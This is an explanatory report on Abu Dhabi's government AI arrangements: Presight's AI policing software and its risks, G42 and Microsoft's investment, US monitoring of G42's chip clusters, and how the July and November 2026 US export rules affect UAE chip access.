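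A renewal rate of 100% could mean that customers are happy with the software, or that they would find it hard to leave. When an analyst asked whether Presight had something close to exclusivity in Abu Dhabi, Pramotedham replied that it was "the dominant player in Abu Dhabi for certain". He said this was because G42 can supply everything from infrastructure to finished software. In the first half of 2026, Presight owed related parties 42% of its direct costs, for subcontracting and project supplies. The accounts describe the prices of related-party transactions as "mutually agreed". Taxpayers can't tell from this whether an outside company would have charged less.

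### The policing software

The police agreement of 28 July 2025 covers Presight's AI-Policing Suite, which combines generative AI, AI agents and data analysis. Presight (2025) listed its uses as crime prevention, real-time threat detection, digital forensics and predictive analytics. Pramotedham later called the suite "an agentic AI platform for investigation" and described the first police contract as a foundation for AI policing across all of Abu Dhabi.

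An investigative AI agent might search several databases for a name, connect the person to a phone and a car, and write a summary for a detective. The detective would still decide whether to make an arrest, but the software would have selected much of the evidence the detective saw. Presight has not explained how its "digital investigator" divides this work with officers.

"Predictive analytics" is vague too. It could mean forecasting where burglaries are likely, which can change patrol routes, or forecasting which people will offend, which can put someone under suspicion before a crime has happened. Presight did not specify which kind it was supplying. Both kinds rely on police records, which reflect where officers have looked for crime as well as where it occurred. If a forecast sends more patrols to a district where migrant workers live, those patrols will record more offences there, and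 the new records will seem to confirm the forecast.

A different problem with real-time threat detection is that real threats are rare. A system might scan 100,000 people, ten of whom are dangerous, and correctly flag all ten but also wrongly flag 1% of the others. The police would get about 1,010 alerts, about 1,000 of them for innocent people, and the supplier could still truthfully call the system 99% accurate. To judge the Abu Dhabi software, an outsider would need to know how many of its alerts were wrong, and the July announcement did not include that figure.

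Mistakes could also affect prosecutors' investigations. Presight has a preliminary agreement with the UAE's federal prosecutors to develop a language model for legal work, which would help them communicate in 45 languages during investigations. That could be useful in a country where many suspects and witnesses don't speak Arabic. But one mistranslated answer could change the meaning of a statement, so an interpreter would need to be able to check the translation against the recording.

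### Could the police combine all this data?

Abu Dhabi is collecting more data in forms that computers can search and link. In October 2025 the Department of Government Enablement (2025) presented facial recognition for hotel check-in and a system that combines health data into a model of the emirate's population. The Department of Municipalities and Transport announced a partnership with the Chinese camera maker Hikvision for "smart surveillance". If the energy sector's data hub holds detailed records of household electricity use, it could also show when people are at home.

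None of these announcements describes a link to the police software. Each system has a reasonable purpose, but together they could track a person through hotels, streets, clinics and home. Agencies would ordinarily need the DGE's approval to connect their systems. That is a safeguard on paper, but the DGE also promotes data sharing across government, and its contract with Presight includes system integration.

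The police and Presight have answered such concerns only in general terms. In the July announcement, they promised to emphasise "ethical AI usage" but did not define it. Major General Nasir Sultan Al-Yabhouni of the Abu Dhabi Police said the technology would help officers to respond faster and "make smarter decisions", which implies that officers will still make the decisions. The announcement did not cover whether the police would tell people that the software had flagged them, or how someone could challenge a mistake.

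## What did the United States ask for in return, and can it still affect the arrangement?

In return for access to advanced American chips, G42 removed its Huawei equipment, accepted security rules drawn up with Microsoft, and agreed to let US officials monitor its computing clusters. The US can still affect Abu Dhabi's government cloud, mainly by limiting the new chips that Core42 can buy. Core42's current permission to buy them ends on 6 April 2027, the DGE's target year for becoming "AI-native".

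These conditions apply to the companies. No source found ties the DGE's own agreement of March 2025 to a specific US condition.

### Microsoft's investment in G42

In April 2024, Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42 in exchange for a minority stake and a board seat for Brad Smith. Microsoft did not disclose the size of its stake. G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential infrastructure to Azure.

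Its announcement did not mention Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and computing company that the US government treats as a security risk. But G42 had removed Huawei equipment from its operations before the investment, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. G42's commitment covered its own systems, and it doesn't seem to have stopped the emirate's agencies from buying Chinese technology. The Department of Municipalities and Transport announced its Hikvision partnership eighteen months later.

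The investment made Microsoft a part-owner of G42 as well as its supplier. Their work on government cloud predates the investment, since they were already planning a sovereign cloud in 2023. The DGE's cloud agreement could therefore have grown out of that work without any push from Washington.

### The assurance agreement

The investment came with the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which commits both companies to meet or exceed US standards. Microsoft lists the areas it covers:

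- cybersecurity and physical security;
- export controls and technology transfer;
- data protection and responsible AI;
- "Know Your Customer" checks, meaning checks on who is buying a service and who is behind them.

The customer checks matter most for a cloud company because a Chinese firm that can't buy an advanced chip might still rent time on one, perhaps through a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name.

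The agreement's text does not appear to be public. Microsoft says that it consulted both governments and members of both parties in the US Congress on the drafting, and changed the text in response to their suggestions. Outsiders can't check what those changes were, or how the companies must prove that they comply.

It is also unclear who can enforce the agreement. Despite the word "intergovernmental", the parties are Microsoft and G42. Microsoft can presumably enforce it as a contract, and TNW reports that Microsoft has the right to audit how G42 uses its technology. But Microsoft has mixed incentives, because exposing a serious breach would damage a company it partly owns. Microsoft has not said whether either government could take a breach to court. The US government has had the simpler option of refusing permission for more chips.

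### The chips and the monitoring system

In May 2025 the two governments agreed on a framework called the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), it came with plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, starting with a one-gigawatt data centre, and G42 was to lead the consortium. The partnership allows up to 500,000 of Nvidia's latest chips a year, according to TNW.

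The permissions that followed were much smaller:

| Recipient | When approved | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Under the Biden administration | Equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips |
| Microsoft | September 2025 | Equivalent of 60,400 more A100s, as newer GB300 chips |
| G42 | November 2025 | 35,000 GB300-class systems |

Microsoft's share looks larger than it was because the approvals are counted in different chips. A GB300 is several times as powerful as the older A100, so G42's single approval was probably for more computing power than Microsoft's two combined. Peng Xiao said in January 2026 that the first deliveries would be used for the initial 200 megawatts of Stargate, a planned one-gigawatt cluster.

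Microsoft's chips are more directly linked to the DGE. Microsoft uses them to run AI models and its Copilot assistants in the UAE, and the DGE's promise to keep Copilot processing in the country depends on having enough suitable chips there. The US licences therefore probably made that promise possible, although neither Microsoft nor the DGE has said that it depended on them.

G42 also made a concession on monitoring. In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official responsible for economic policy, told a congressional hearing that G42 had agreed to build a "common operating picture" of its own infrastructure, a system he called "unprecedented". According to TNW, this would let US policymakers confirm that nobody was using G42's clusters in the UAE in violation of American export rules.

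This could affect the Abu Dhabi government's most sensitive work, because Core42's Signature cloud runs on equipment in G42's data centres. If that equipment counts as a G42 cluster, American officials could be monitoring a cloud that Core42 sells as free of foreign control. The system would need to show at least which customers were using the chips, though not necessarily their files. It is unclear from Helberg's account, as TNW relays it, how much officials can see.

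### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026 the US loosened its export controls on the UAE for AI chips, military equipment, satellites and spacecraft (Freifeld, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, Reuters, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the change partly by citing the UAE's help during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. So the UAE's military support had also become part of the bargain.

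The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, lets an exporter ship chips without a licence only if the "ultimate consignee" and all "end users" are on an approved list. Roughly, these are the organisation that finally receives the chips and those that use them. Some press coverage had given the impression that chips were licence-free for everyone in the country, which the law firm Squire Patton Boggs corrected in *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026).

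| Approved recipients | End date | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies | None | Excludes state-owned corporations and agencies' contractors |
| Microsoft and seven other US companies | None | Includes their subsidiaries |
| G42 and Core42 | 6 April 2027, unless BIS acts | No general approval for G42's other subsidiaries |

Presight and Inception are not on the list. The rule extends a company's approval to its subsidiaries only if the company is American, so the two would apparently need a licence to receive advanced chips of their own. They could still run their software on chips owned by others.

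It is not certain that the DGE counts as a UAE government agency. The rule's examples, the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces, are both federal, while the DGE belongs to the emirate. The rule does not exclude an emirate's departments, so it is reasonable to assume they qualify, but an exporter might want BIS to confirm it.

Although approval has no end date, BIS could presumably remove a company from the list as quickly as it introduced the rule. It brought the rule into force on the day it released it, without first asking for public comment. Approved recipients also remain subject to separate bans on dangerous uses and users.

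### One order of chips, before and after April

An Abu Dhabi agency that needs new chips for an AI system to summarise medical files could rent computing power from Microsoft or Core42, or buy and run the chips itself.

| Who buys, receives and runs the chips | Up to 6 April 2027 | After 6 April 2027, if BIS does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| The agency | No licence needed | No licence needed |
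| Core42 | No licence needed | Licence needed |

The approvals of Microsoft and Core42, and Core42's end date, come directly from the rule. The rest of the table depends on the inferences that the agency counts as part of the UAE government and that, for the rented chips, it is either not an end user or an approved one. BIS has long held that renting out computing power is not in itself an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). This suggests that the cloud company is the end user. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) tells exporters to check every end user against the list in any case.

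An agency probably couldn't avoid Core42's deadline by paying for the chips and having Core42 run them. The test is who receives and uses the chips, not who pays for them, and an agency's approval does not cover its contractors. The agency would need its own data centre and staff to run it, which is much of what it hires Core42 to provide.

Existing systems could keep running after the deadline. The licence requirement applies when a company exports chips to the UAE or transfers them within the country, and nothing in the rule requires Core42 to return chips it already has. Core42 could also apply for ordinary licences, as Microsoft did for years. The deadline would probably cause delays, and uncertainty for anyone planning a system that needs more chips in 2028.

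That harm would mainly affect the government's most sensitive AI. Microsoft can keep adding chips to Azure without a licence, but secret work has to stay on Signature. Signature gives Abu Dhabi more control over daily operations than Azure does, but its growth depends more on a US government decision.

### Could G42 become an American company?

BIS wrote that if G42 and Core42 "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they will have to apply to keep their approval. It did not define a "U.S. company". An American majority owner might be enough, or the companies might have to move their headquarters to the United States.

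The wording of the list itself is stricter. Both approvals end automatically unless BIS gives notice, with no exception for a company that has become American. On that reading, G42 would need notice from BIS even if it had sold itself to American investors.

Applying looks simpler, and G42 could win approval without changing its owners. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide on a request, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. But BIS would judge the request on US national security and foreign policy interests, so it could refuse or ask for something more.

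In July 2026 Al Bayan relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors. TNW later relayed a Bloomberg report that executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Another option was to set up a new company in the United States. Bloomberg's anonymous sources said G42 had made no final decision. G42 told Bloomberg that it was focused on its long-term growth strategy and did not comment on confidential discussions.

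American ownership would make the arrangement more secure, since every American company on the BIS list has approval without an end date. But BIS can change that list, including Microsoft's entry, so TNW overstates the protection when it argues that American ownership "converts a licence into a property right" and is the only structure that would not need renewing.

Selling a majority stake in Core42 to an American owner could solve Abu Dhabi's chip problem but reduce its sovereignty. The sale could bring Core42 within closer reach of US courts, which already have jurisdiction over Microsoft, and weaken Signature's promise to keep foreign jurisdictions out. It would also put foreigners in control of a company that the emirate treats as an instrument of national policy. A new American company that owned only some of the chips might limit both effects, but BIS would have to accept it as the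 recipient.

### Did the November 2026 rule change this?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It is an "interim final rule", so it already applies, but BIS can revise it after public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. According to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round limits on American chips.

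Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the customer's ultimate parent is based there. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of the chips' combined computing power. An A100 chip is rated at 4,992, so the threshold equals about 2,400 A100s, or roughly 3% of the computing power covered by Microsoft's UAE licences.

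The new control applies to approved recipients too, because it is in part 744 of the export regulations, and BIS had specified in July that being on the UAE list does not override that part. An Abu Dhabi agency's own work would not trigger the control. But if Core42 also rented enough computing power to Chinese companies from the same data centre, or from others linked to it, new chips for that site would need a licence. Data centres already providing that much to Chinese companies must get a licence within 90 days or risk losing access to future exports.

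The rule also gives the monitoring of G42 a clearer purpose, because there is now a general limit on renting out chips remotely that the monitoring could help to enforce. When Helberg described the system in February, US export controls did not generally bar a foreign data centre from doing this, although the conditions of a particular licence might have.

The April deadline probably still stands. The November rule's summary does not mention the UAE, and the five countries it newly singles out for chip licences are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rule does rescind the worldwide requirement that BIS used in July as the basis for the UAE's licence requirement for the most advanced chips. But BIS describes the new country controls as additions to "current license requirements", which suggests that it did not mean to lift the UAE's requirement.

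### The dispute in Washington

The main security objection is that Chinese companies could obtain or use American chips through the UAE. US officials have worried more broadly about Chinese firms buying advanced servers through subsidiaries abroad. At the February hearing, Helberg said that, to the best of his knowledge after thorough due diligence, G42 had cut its ties to China. In July, the UAE's trade minister, Thani Al Zeyoudi, dismissed the concern about chips being diverted.

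Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some commentary on the July rule "inaccurate" and argued that the change would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). He has an obvious interest in the outcome, but monitored sales may be easier to police than smuggled ones, and TNW does not cite any case of G42 passing chips to China. Published results from the monitoring system would be better evidence than assurances from either side.

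In November the UAE also signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States and eight other countries. The declaration aims to combat the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology, according to *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026). Signing it supports the UAE's claim to be a trustworthy partner, but doesn't show whether the country's controls work.

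A company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency business of the Trump family, shortly before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Democrats objected to the purchase at the February hearing because the chip approvals came months later. Helberg replied that this criticism wrongly assumed the UAE could not otherwise have had the technology. He said the United States wants to export AI chips.

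BIS added to the controversy in the July rule by promising to "favorably review" chip licence applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs. MGX had used a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, attacked the decision and called on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about it, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

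TNW notes that nobody has made a finding of improper conduct, and the order of events does not prove that a particular payment led to a particular approval. Helberg's answer is plausible, since Microsoft had also won UAE chip licences under the previous administration. But a president still has a conflict of interest when his family does business with people who need his government's permission, and Helberg gave his answer five months before the promise to MGX.

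The dispute matters for Abu Dhabi's government because G42's and Core42's approvals are at the US administration's discretion. Morrison Foerster noted predictions of "intense congressional oversight" of the administration's policy on chips and China, so Congress is likely to look closely at any decision to extend the approvals in April.
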